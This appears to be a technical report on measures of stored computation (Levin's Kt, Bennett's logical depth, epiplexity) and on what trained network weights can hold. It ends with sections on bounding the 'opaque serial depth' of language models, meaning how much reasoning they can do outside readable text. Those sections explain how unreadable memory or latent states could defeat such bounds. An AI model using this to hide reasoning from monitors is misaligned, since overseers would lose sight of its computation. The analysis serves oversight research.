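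A more radical proposal avoids defining security at all. A theorem would state only that any attack on system X can be turned into an attack on system Y. But if Y is a hash function, a program that prints a collision always exists, so the theorem is true even if X offers no security. Bernstein and Lange try several rewordings and find that each one either still allows such empty theorems or rules out standard proofs. Telling a useful theorem from an empty one requires asking how hard the attack on Y is to find, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

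### Levin's Kt

Constructivity is close to some older measures of information. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. This takes no account of time, so the AES tables have a small K despite the 2¹²⁸ steps it takes to fill them. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes both:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t, over all programs p that print x in t steps,

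where |p| is the length of p in bits. Doubling the running time adds one bit.

The logarithm makes Kt match the time a blind search takes. If a search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a 2^(−|p|) share of the computing time, a program that needs t steps finishes after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, which is 2^Kt. A program that is ten bits longer has to run about a thousand times faster to be found as soon.

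The table of about a million game moves from the start of this report filled 21 million bits. Filling it took about 10¹⁹ steps, or 2⁶³. If the program that computes a move is 10,000 bits long and nobody can improve on it, the table's Kt is about 10,063. A string of 10,000 random bits has a Kt of about 10,013, since the best program contains the string and prints it. So Kt is nearly the same for the result of thousands of years of computation as for 10,000 coin flips. It is useful as an overall measure of program length and running time, but it does not separate stored work from mere information.

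### Logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth, introduced in 1988, does separate them. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, gives the definition in this form:

x is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints x in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits.

A program can be compressed by s bits if some other program, at least s bits shorter, prints it. Bennett treats a string's shortest program as the most plausible explanation of its origin. A program that can be compressed by s bits relies on s bits of unexplained assumptions, which coin flips would supply with a probability of about 2^(−s). A string is deep if every program that prints it quickly relies on so many of these assumptions that chance would be very unlikely to supply them.

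A string of 21 million zeros is shallow because a tiny program prints it quickly. A string of 21 million coin flips is shallow too, since its shortest program contains the string and copies it out. The table of moves is deep, at about 10¹⁹ steps, if there is no quick way to find the moves. Any program that prints the table much faster must contain a large part of it, so that program is far longer than the 10,000 bits it could be compressed to.

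That condition matters because logical depth measures the work a string requires, which can be much less than the work somebody did to produce it. A developer might spend 10¹⁹ steps on a search and get a string of zeros. If someone discovered a short, fast method for choosing moves, that would show the table had always been shallow.

Bennett also distinguishes deep strings from strings that only lead to a long computation. A table of answers to the halting problem is deep, but Chaitin's Omega is shallow and random, because whoever uses it must still do nearly all the work.

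The definition makes the connection with constructivity exact. A program that can be compressed by s bits must be at least s bits long. So if an attack A is d-deep with s bits of significance, any program B shorter than s bits needs at least d steps to print A. Limiting the size and running time of B therefore rules out any attack whose depth exceeds the time limit and whose significance exceeds the size limit.

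No string can have more significance than its own length, give or take a small constant, so very short strings can't be deep. Of the two developers described earlier, one chose a planning program's 40-bit setting by coin flips and the other by exhaustive search. Both settings are shallow, because the quickest way to print 40 bits is also about the shortest. Bennett's relative version of depth can distinguish them. If the planning program and the scoring test are given, "the setting with the highest score" is a very short description of the second developer's choice. Following that description takes about 10¹⁸ steps, while any fast program has to contain most of the 40 bits. The second developer's setting is therefore deep relative to the planning program and the test, while the coin flipper's almost certainly isn't.

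### Why depth grows slowly

Bennett proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and that a fast process that uses random choices can do so only with a small probability. He calls this the slow growth law.

The reason is that a fast program for the input, followed by a fast process, is a fast program for the output. Suppose a program g, 100 bits long, turns x into y in t steps, and that y is d-deep with 1,000 bits of significance. If a program p prints x in fewer than d − t steps, then running p and then g prints y in fewer than d steps, so the two programs together must be compressible by 1,000 bits. No more than about 100 of those bits can come from g, so p must be compressible by about 900. This is true of every such program p, so x was already nearly as deep as y.

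If g also flips coins, the flips become part of the explanation, and some of the 1,000 bits could come from a pattern in them. But the chance that a run of coin flips can be compressed by k bits is at most about 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose x is shallow, so that some fast p can be compressed by no more than 50 bits. Then about 850 bits have to come from the coin flips, which has a chance of around 2⁻⁸⁵⁰.

The law doesn't prevent a fast process from copying a deep string. Bennett compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the same flask after a single bacterium gets in. The second flask soon fills with bacteria, but its depth hardly increases, because the first bacterium already contained evidence of a long evolutionary history.

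### Depth in bits

Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, in *Computational Depth*, proposed a simpler measure. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within a time limit t, which can depend on the length of x. The computational depth of x is

K^t(x) − K(x),

the number of extra bits a program needs if it has to be fast.

The table below applies the four measures to three strings of 21 million bits, with a time limit of a billion steps for computational depth. It assumes, as before, that a 10,000-bit program computes the moves and that there is no shortcut.

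| String | K | Kt | Logical depth | Computational depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | Tiny | Tiny | About 10⁷ steps | Near 0 |
| Coin flips | 21 million bits | 21 million bits | About 10⁷ steps | Near 0 |
| Table of moves | 10,000 bits | 10,063 bits | About 10¹⁹ steps | About 21 million bits |

The two kinds of depth describe the same tradeoff between running time and program length. Logical depth is the running time of the fastest program with a chosen number of extra bits, and computational depth is the number of extra bits a program needs to finish within a chosen time. Antunes, Matos and colleagues (2008) quantified the relationship between the two in *Depth as Randomness Deficiency*.

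Fortnow's group also proved that there are many deep strings. More than half of all 1,000-bit strings can't be printed within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps by any program of up to 998 bits, because there are fewer than half as many such programs as strings. If these strings are listed in order, each of the first 2⁵⁰⁰ can be described in little more than 500 bits by its position in the list. But a program that prints one of them within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps must be at least 999 bits long, so each has a computational depth of nearly 500 bits.

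The same paper connects depth with the circuits discussed earlier. If an ordinary program can solve a problem at all, and a fast program can solve it by consulting a table that is shallow in the paper's precise sense, then the problem has circuits of polynomial size. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, a shallow table that made every NP problem easy would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so any table that did so would almost certainly have to be deep.

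### What nobody can compute

K cannot be computed. Producing a short program that outputs x is enough to show that K(x) is small, but showing that K(x) is large requires ruling out every shorter program, including those that are still running. Gregory Chaitin proved that every fixed system of axioms has a limit, and that the system cannot prove that any particular string's K exceeds it. According to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits.

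Kt can be computed in principle. Every string has a program that simply contains it, which puts an upper bound on Kt and leaves a finite number of programs and running times to try. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so exact calculation is infeasible except for very short strings. Constructivity with a cap on B's running time has the same problem, because computing it would require trying every B up to the size limit.

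Both kinds of depth depend on K, so neither can be computed exactly. Bennett points out that, with exponential effort, someone can prove that a string is deep by finding a shorter version of every fast program that prints it. But nobody can prove that a long, random-looking string is shallow, because that would require showing that some fast program for it can't be shortened. Similarly, any short, slow program that prints x gives a lower bound on its computational depth, but there is no general way to get an upper bound. An inspector who wants a guarantee that a file contains little stored work therefore has no general way to get one.

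It is also hard to prove that a particular process creates much depth. Bennett notes that nobody can give an example of a system that provably produces depth greater than a polynomial in the memory it uses. Such a proof would require progress on the open question of whether a small memory allows computations that a short running time does not.

### Epiplexity

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a related measure for machine learning, of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a set of data. One of its examples is AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning procedure are both short, so its weights contain very little information as measured by K. Yet the weights are large, and the system plays better than any human. The weights would be deep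 by Bennett's measure, provided no program of similar length could produce them much faster than the training did.

Let X be a random set of data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to possible data, choose the one that minimizes

|P| + the average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the sum of the two terms smallest. The second term for that program is called time-bounded entropy, and it measures what remains unpredictable.

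A pseudorandom generator shows how this measure differs from the others. It is a short, fast program that stretches a seed of, say, 256 random bits into a million bits that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. K and Kt are both small for the output because the generator and the seed are enough to reproduce it. An observer who doesn't know the seed can't predict the output or learn anything from it. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant.

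Epiplexity, like the 2000 definition of an attacker, doesn't count the work that went into finding the program P. It limits P's running time to T and measures its length, |P|, but a short, fast program can still be hard to find. This gap is smaller in practice. Searching through all programs is intractable, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks, and they encode the training process instead of the finished weights. Decoding the result requires repeating the training, so the training counts toward the program's running time.

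The simpler method uses the training loss, which measures in bits how poorly the model predicts each new token, or piece of text. Suppose the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, then stays there. Over those million tokens, the loss averages 3 bits per token above its final level, so the estimate is 3 million bits. A stricter method trains a second model on the first model's output and adds up the differences between their predictions. The two methods usually rank datasets similarly, although the simpler one tends to give larger estimates.

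The proven lower bound is far below these estimates. Finzi and colleagues proved that, if certain cryptographic functions exist, the epiplexity of some n-bit data grows at least as fast as log n. For a trillion bits of data, log₂ n is only about 40.

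## Trained weights as a form of advice

A trained network's weights resemble an advice string because developers fix them before any question arrives and use the same weights for every question. If M is the program that runs the network and α is its list of weights, the answer to a question x is M(x, α), as in the definition of advice.

The definition of advice allows more than training can achieve. The advice can be any string, even one that no program could compute, whereas developers have to compute weights in finite time. It can also be the best possible string for each input length. Developers have to learn one set of weights from examples, usually for inputs of many lengths, and accept that the network will get some of them wrong.

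### What examples can add to a fast program

Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2020), in *Power of data in quantum machine learning*, defined a class of problems that a fast program can solve with the help of training data. The class's name, BPP/samp, combines "samples" with BPP, the class of problems that fast randomized algorithms can solve. One program generates random inputs of length n, each paired with its correct answer. A second program receives polynomially many of these examples and a new input x. It must answer in polynomial time and be right with probability at least 2/3 for every x. Its time limit covers both learning and answering, so the only help it gets beyond that limit is the work of finding the examples' correct answers.

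A single solved example can make an otherwise unsolvable problem easy. Suppose the task is to say whether a number is even, except that at some input lengths every answer is reversed. Whether the answers at length n are reversed depends on whether program number n halts. Without an example, no program can solve this at every length, because it would also solve the halting problem. One example of length n is enough to tell whether the answers at that length are reversed. If an even number is marked "no", they are. Huang and colleagues use a general version of this construction.

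They acknowledge that nobody could collect such data, but physical experiments can supply answers that are very hard to compute. They give the example of a quantum system whose measured output is

f(x) = the sum of B_kl × x_k × x_l over all pairs k and l,

where x is a list of p numbers. The p² coefficients B_kl may be beyond any ordinary computer to calculate from a description of the system. But a learner can estimate f from measurements, and the number it needs grows with p²/ε², where ε is the average error allowed. For p = 100 there are 10,000 coefficients, and halving the error takes four times as many measurements. The number doesn't depend on how hard the coefficients are to calculate, because the experiment has already done that work.

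Any problem that can be solved with training data of this kind can also be solved with advice. Huang and colleagues prove that BPP/samp lies inside P/poly by the same method that replaced coin flips with a fixed string, but the string now also records training sets. For 40-bit inputs, 720 well-chosen training sets are enough if the learner runs once on each and takes the majority answer.

Earlier work left open whether the data could be as powerful as advice. Pérez-Guijarro (2024) proved in *On classical advice, sampling advice and complexity assumptions for learning separations* that the data is strictly weaker than advice. The proof goes through a list of all fast learning programs and, at a suitable input length for each one, picks a function that the program fails to learn.

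An advice string can contain information that a learner would fail to find from examples. Suppose a function answers "yes" for one secret 100-bit password and "no" for every other string. A 100-bit advice string can contain the password. But if a learner gets a million randomly drawn examples, there is always some password whose chance of appearing among them is less than one in 10²⁴. With that password, the learner almost certainly sees only "no" answers, and can't distinguish the function from one that always answers "no".

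This weakness disappears if someone who knows the advice can choose how often each input appears. To pass on the bits 0110, they can make the second and third inputs twice as common as the first and fourth. A learner recovers the bits by counting the inputs, without looking at the answers. Pérez-Guijarro shows that 1,200q³ examples are enough to pass on q bits this way, so training data from an unrestricted source is exactly as powerful as advice. In principle, a developer can put the results of a long computation into a model just by selecting its training data.

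Both of these classes require a correct answer on every input, a much stricter standard than developers apply to trained models. A learner that always outputs "no" to the password question is right on all but one of 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. Pérez-Guijarro also defines average-case learning, which lets the learner fail on a small share of the likely inputs and is closer to how engineers judge networks. This standard is easier to meet, but a high average score doesn't show how the learner performs on rare inputs.

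### A transformer can read a circuit from its weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention fetches information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then processes the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can match any circuit of T gates if it is allowed to write roughly T intermediate tokens before answering.

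The construction writes one token for each gate. A transformer has a stored list of numbers for each position in the text, which normally tells it where it is. Li and colleagues use this list to hold the type of the next gate and the positions of that gate's inputs. Take a circuit with two input bits that answers 1 only if the first is 0 and the second is 1:

1. Positions 1 and 2 hold the input bits, say 0 and 1.
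2. The list for position 2 specifies "NOT, position 1". The network fetches the 0, applies NOT, and writes 1 at position 3.
3. The list for position 3 specifies "AND, positions 2 and 3". The network fetches 1 and 1, and writes the answer, 1, at position 4.

These stored lists amount to a circuit description like the one used earlier as an advice string. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers solve exactly the problems in P/poly. These include the version of the halting problem with one question per input length, because Li and colleagues allow different weights for each length.

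William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied the uniform case, in which one fixed description determines the transformer for every input length. They proved that with polynomially many tokens, these transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Both results allow polynomially many tokens and use a fixed number of layers. They differ in what the weights may contain, which a cap on tokens doesn't restrict.

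A token cap does limit the size of the circuit a model can run. In the construction above, 1,000 tokens allow only 1,000 gates. A wider network can do more with each token, and Li and colleagues prove that T tokens then allow T + 1 steps, each as powerful as a full pass through the network. They also trained small transformers to track five objects through a sequence of shuffles. Networks without intermediate tokens mostly scored about 20%, no better than guessing, while those that wrote out the intermediate arrangements learned the task.

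The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Like the attacks that Bernstein and Lange criticized, they could be impossible to find in practice.

### How many bits the weights hold

Each of a model's weights usually takes up 16 or 32 bits on disk, but training doesn't fill all of that space with information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) measured how much it does fill by training models on random text, which has no patterns, so a model can predict it better than chance only by storing it.

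Suppose a sequence consists of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048. Recording it takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits. If a trained model predicts the tokens so well that 200 bits of corrections suffice to reconstruct the sequence, the model has stored 504 bits about it. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over the whole training set and enlarged the set until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This limit averaged 3.51 for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the bits per weight raised it by only 9%.

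The figure is lower for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic data with a known amount of information and found that they stored 2 bits per parameter. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports from the same research that models must see each fact many times to store this much. They reach 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit after 100.

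Newer measurements have mostly stayed in this range. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the weights of a small model on random sequences for a long time. Adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, held between 2.0 and 3.4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found a much lower figure, 0.78, for small transformers that memorized random labels, though storage still grew in proportion to the number of parameters.

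Compressing the weights after training can destroy much of the knowledge they hold. Rounding them to 8 bits loses almost none of it, but rounding them to 4 bits reduces the 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight to about 0.7. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, found that some models trained from the start with only three possible values per weight kept as little as 6% of the facts that an ordinary model of the same size stored. These models learned many facts and then lost most of them late in training. Changing the training schedule prevented much of the loss, so the failure came more from the training process than from a lack of room.

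A model can also store more without doing much more work per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only a few parts of the network run for each token, yet according to *Saying, Not Knowing*, such models keep nearly all the capacity of their full set of weights. A developer can therefore enlarge the advice many times over while barely changing the number of operations per token, so a runtime cap would hardly limit the increase.

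None of these figures measures the computation used to learn the bits. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on addition in two ways. In supervised training, the adapter learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it produced its own answers and received rewards for good ones. At equal accuracy, the supervised version stored about three times as much information specific to its training examples. A right-or-wrong reward conveys at most about one bit per answer, but the model may write thousands of tokens to produce that answer. A bit learned this way can therefore take far more computation than a bit copied from a document.

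### What a trillion parameters could tabulate

A trillion parameters at 3.6 bits each hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. A table with a yes or no for every input of n bits needs 2ⁿ bits, so the largest complete table that fits is for n = 41, which is about five typed characters. The limit is n = 40 at 2 bits per parameter, and it would be n = 43 even if all 16 bits of every weight were usable.

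*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives the general form of this limit by applying the earlier counting argument to networks. Storing an arbitrary answer to each of K questions, chosen from V possible answers, takes at least K × log₂ V bits of weights. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so naming one takes about 17 bits. A table of the next token after every possible pair of tokens has 10 billion entries and needs about 170 billion bits, which fits easily in the trillion parameters. A table for every possible triple needs nearly 5,000 times as much space as those parameters provide.

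A table that listed only likely questions and left out the triples nobody writes would be smaller, but the weights could not hold even the training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/1,900 of the text. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, the weights could hold only about half a percent of it. In the experiments on real text, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data than that, they stored less about each passage and more of the patterns that passages share.

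Most of what a large model does therefore can't come from a plain table. Its weights must hold more compact information that applies to many inputs, such as rules, partial results and procedures. Instead of a table, 3.6 trillion bits could describe a circuit of about 50 billion gates, which could accept inputs thousands of bits long. Two experiments from 2024 show what such stored structure can replace.

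### Chess without search

Chess programs normally choose a move by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this search they could move into a network's weights. They extracted 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Then they ran Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning would have taken one processor about 24 years to compute.

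They trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network scores each legal move separately, usually about 30 of them, and plays the one with the highest score, without examining the opponent's replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. In a tournament between programs, the results were as follows:

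| Player | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero with search | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| 270-million-parameter transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| 9-million-parameter transformer | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
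| AlphaZero, value network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |

The network recovered much of its teacher's strength but was still 412 rating points behind, which means it would score about 9% against its teacher by the usual rating formula. It took an average of 57 milliseconds per position, compared with about 1.5 seconds for Stockfish. At those speeds, it would have to play about 520 million moves to save as much time as was spent labelling positions. That is almost the number of positions in the training set, so the network saves little more computation than the table of game moves, though it also works on positions that no one prepared.

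The weights can't contain a list of the training positions. At 3.6 bits per parameter, 270 million parameters hold less than 2 bits per position, and each position came with about 29 separate estimates. Giving the teacher, Stockfish, more time to search didn't necessarily improve the network. When Ruoss and colleagues gave it ten times as long per move, a network with 9 million parameters solved 83.3% of puzzles, compared with 84.0% before. That network was probably too small to learn the more precise estimates.

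Others soon narrowed the gap. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used a training method that gives partial credit for nearly correct estimates, and the network's puzzle score caught up with that of AlphaZero using search. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the method for the results above. Developers of Leela Chess Zero then built stronger networks of similar size that needed fewer operations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows one of these networks finding the only move that draws, which sets up a fortress, a defence the stronger side can't break through.

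A later Leela network, BT4, can choose a move in one pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the 15-layer network as playing at grandmaster level this way and reports that it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Its developers trained it on games it played against itself with search, so the search again took place before the game.

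### Multiplication without written steps

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, moved a different kind of work into the weights. Language models multiply long numbers much better when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The team first trained GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter model, to write out every step. They then removed the first eight tokens of these steps from the training examples, continued training, removed the next eight, and so on until only the question and the answer remained.

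For 12 × 34, the full working is 48 + 360. The training examples first include all of it, later only the end of the 360, and finally none. For two 9-digit numbers, the working takes 246 tokens, so removing it takes about 31 rounds. The finished model outputs the digits of the answer directly after the question, still with one pass per token.

The model got 99% of 9-digit multiplications right and ran about 11 times as fast as a model that wrote out the steps. With ordinary training on questions and answers, the same model got none of the 9-digit problems right and only 29% of the 4-digit ones. GPT-4, a far larger model, got 4% of the 4-digit problems right when it had to answer directly.

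Training used 808,000 examples, about one in a trillion of the possible pairs of 9-digit numbers, so the model can't have been looking up answers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined what a smaller, two-layer model had learned when trained in the same way on 4-digit numbers. Its first layer computes products of pairs of digits and stores them at various positions in the text. The second retrieves the products needed for each digit of the answer.

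In 1234 × 5678 = 7,006,652, the third digit from the right depends on 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6, which add up to 61. Adding the 5 carried from the right gives 66, so the digit is 6. The network's weights hold a procedure for combining digits, and it works on pairs of numbers that never appeared in training.

The same network reached less than 1% accuracy with ordinary training, and a 12-layer network did no better. Both learned the digits at the ends of the answer but not the ones in the middle. Bai and colleagues then also trained the network to predict the running sum, and it learned to multiply perfectly without seeing any written steps. The network had been able to represent the procedure all along, but ordinary training had not found the weights. A theorem that suitable weights exist, such as the one by Li and colleagues, would also have been true of the failed network.

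The method has limits. Deng and colleagues couldn't remove all the steps for 11-digit numbers, though a model that kept some of them was right more than 70% of the time at four times the usual speed. Of two training runs for 9-digit numbers that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. On school-level word problems, Mistral 7B scored 51% without written steps, compared with 38% after ordinary training and 68% with the steps. Removing the steps gradually raised another model, Phi-3, only from 28% to 31%.

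Multiplication can also be done with very little stored information and many steps. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, arranged the products of individual bits in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbours. Repeating this update over many rounds carries out long multiplication. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 bits, which took 4,106 rounds. A cap of 100 rounds would limit this network to numbers of just under 100 bits. The model by Deng and colleagues could still multiply 9-digit numbers under a cap of 100 tokens, because training had removed the need to write out the 246 tokens of working.

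### How familiar an input has to be

The networks also succeeded on inputs that had not appeared in training. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the chess puzzles were in the training data, so the largest network must have solved at least 95% of the puzzles whose starting positions it had never seen. In the multiplication tests, almost every pair of numbers was new. One could object that a runtime cap would still prevent these networks from handling anything new, because they imitate search or calculation only on familiar inputs. The results contradict this objection if "familiar" means that the same input appeared in training.

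The objection is much stronger if "familiar" means similar in kind to the training data. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rows at the start. The network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. If the two ratings are comparable, it would score about 5% at Fischer random against an opponent of its usual strength. They didn't report this test for the larger networks, which might have done better. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) offers some contrary evidence, finding that a similar network can combine what it has learned in unfamiliar positions.

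Errors in ordinary games also point to a lack of search. Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that a single tactical blunder decided most of its losses to other programs. In one game it captured a pawn with a bishop and lost the bishop after a simple pawn advance. Looking a few moves ahead would normally catch such a mistake. These blunders may partly explain why the network's rating was about 600 points lower against programs than against people, although the two groups of opponents are hard to compare.

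The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It has no memory of earlier moves, so when several moves looked certain to win, it sometimes switched between plans without completing any. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues consulted Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above a 99% chance of winning. The rating of 2895 therefore includes a little search in positions that were almost won.

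For multiplication, the boundary is the length of the numbers. Deng and colleagues prepared separate training data for each length, so their models resemble a circuit family, with different weights for 4, 5, 7 and 9 digits. Wei also tried transformers on the grid of bits. The transformers learned the single-step rule perfectly but failed completely when they had to apply it repeatedly to numbers longer than those in training.

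A runtime cap therefore restricts these systems most on inputs unlike their training data, much as the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues would suggest. But developers choose the training data and can add such inputs to it. Fischer random chess, for example, has only 960 starting arrangements. Stockfish could label 530 million positions from those games too, with another 24 years of processor time, which a few thousand machines could supply in a few days.

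## What a model can do in a single pass of fixed depth

The networks that learned chess and multiplication without written steps do their run-time work within single passes, so a cap on written tokens does not affect it. But a pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, because a network has a fixed number of layers and each layer uses the results of the one before it. The network's serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another in a pass. It is the most precise limit on running time that anyone now applies to AI reasoning.

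### Counting the longest chain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the depth of a network as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function f, provided the circuit isn't too large:

Depth(f) = the smallest possible length of the longest path, over all circuits for f whose size is polynomial in S,

where S is the number of weights. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. Defining depth by the function avoids arguments about what counts as a layer, since two engineers can divide the same computation into layers differently.

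Nobody knows a practical way to find the shallowest circuit. Any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound, though, and the network itself is one. Take the tiny network from the start of this report, with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and compares the result with zero. The four units work at the same time, so this layer adds 2.
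- In the second hidden layer, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds the products in pairs and then adds the two sums (2), and compares the total with zero (1). This layer adds 4.
- The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds the products in two rounds (2), which adds 3.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening a network adds little to its depth because numbers can be added in pairs. Four numbers take two rounds of addition, 1,152 take 11, and 2,304 take 12.

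For a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the longest chain between points that people can read, and call it opaque serial depth. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning makes 1,000 passes in sequence, but the count starts again at every token. They calculated these bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, with T as the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Layers | Depth | Depth at the maximum length |
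|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 of the layers attend to no more than 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading the input and choosing the output token add the remaining 48. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only 2.6 times as deep.

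Depth is an even weaker guide to how much a model can store. An automatic calculator gave a depth bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones, but part of the difference comes from the 91-billion-parameter model having only 28 layers. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for Gemma 4, with a bound of 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and 13,750 for the ordinary model with 31 billion.

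### What the measure has to exclude

The limit on circuit size rules out lookup tables, which could otherwise answer any 80-bit question at a depth of about 80, however long each answer took to work out. The limit hardly matters for today's models. The longest input to Gemma 3 1B is about 590,000 bits, so a full table would be far deeper than the network. But if the model made 1,000 passes in a row without producing anything readable, the chain would be about 4.5 million operations long, which is longer than the table is deep. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call it unreasonable to deny that a system does long serial reasoning just because someone could, in principle, cache all its answers. They also suspect that other shortcuts exist, and suggest that experts might restrict the definition to circuits they judge natural.

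The result also depends on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text all at once and then revises it in up to 48 steps. Each step passes the draft tokens and long lists of numbers to the next. The model's bound is 608,016 if those numbers count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable, which are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound of the matching Gemma 4 model. Engels and colleagues found that they could replace the numbers at each position with the eight most likely tokens without hurting performance, which is good evidence for the lower figure. The higher figure also assumes that the model runs all 48 steps, but it usually stops after 12 to 16.

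Unreadable memory that a model keeps between queries removes the bound. Suppose a model reads stored numbers from its memory, computes with them for one pass, and writes new numbers back. The next query can start from those results and extend the chain of operations by another pass. If Gemma 3 1B worked this way and answered 100 queries a day, the chain behind a single stored item could reach about 160 million operations within a year. The network's layers and width don't limit this growth. Counting the total number of writes would give a bound, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone. Memory stored as readable text doesn't cause this problem, because the count restarts whenever the model writes something down.

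A model's weights are also a form of unreadable memory. Training runs the network, computes corrections from its output and writes them back into the weights, millions of times. As Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge, a naive reading of the definition would therefore give every trained model an enormous depth. They avoid this by excluding training from the AI system they measure. They also exclude training after release if it happens between a model's answers, but they count any updates a model makes to its own weights while working on an answer. The measure needs some such rule to be useful, and this one leaves all offline training outside the bound.

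### Fixing the number before training

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a version that developers could calculate before training a model. They replaced "polynomial in S" with a limit of 10²⁶ gates, because a polynomial limit has no definite meaning for a single network of fixed size. They estimate that the new limit is about a million times what current frontier models need. The limit can be this high because complexity theorists doubt that moderately increasing width can reduce depth much. It still allows lookup tables for very short inputs, since there are only about 10²⁴ possible strings of 80 bits.

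Their gates can also do more work than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. By packing two 16-bit numbers into one gate input and merging neighbouring operations, they lowered the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954 without changing the model. Since the number depends so heavily on bookkeeping, they advise companies to report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, calculated in the same way. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

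L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count. Doubling the width adds 104, while doubling the number of layers doubles the result.

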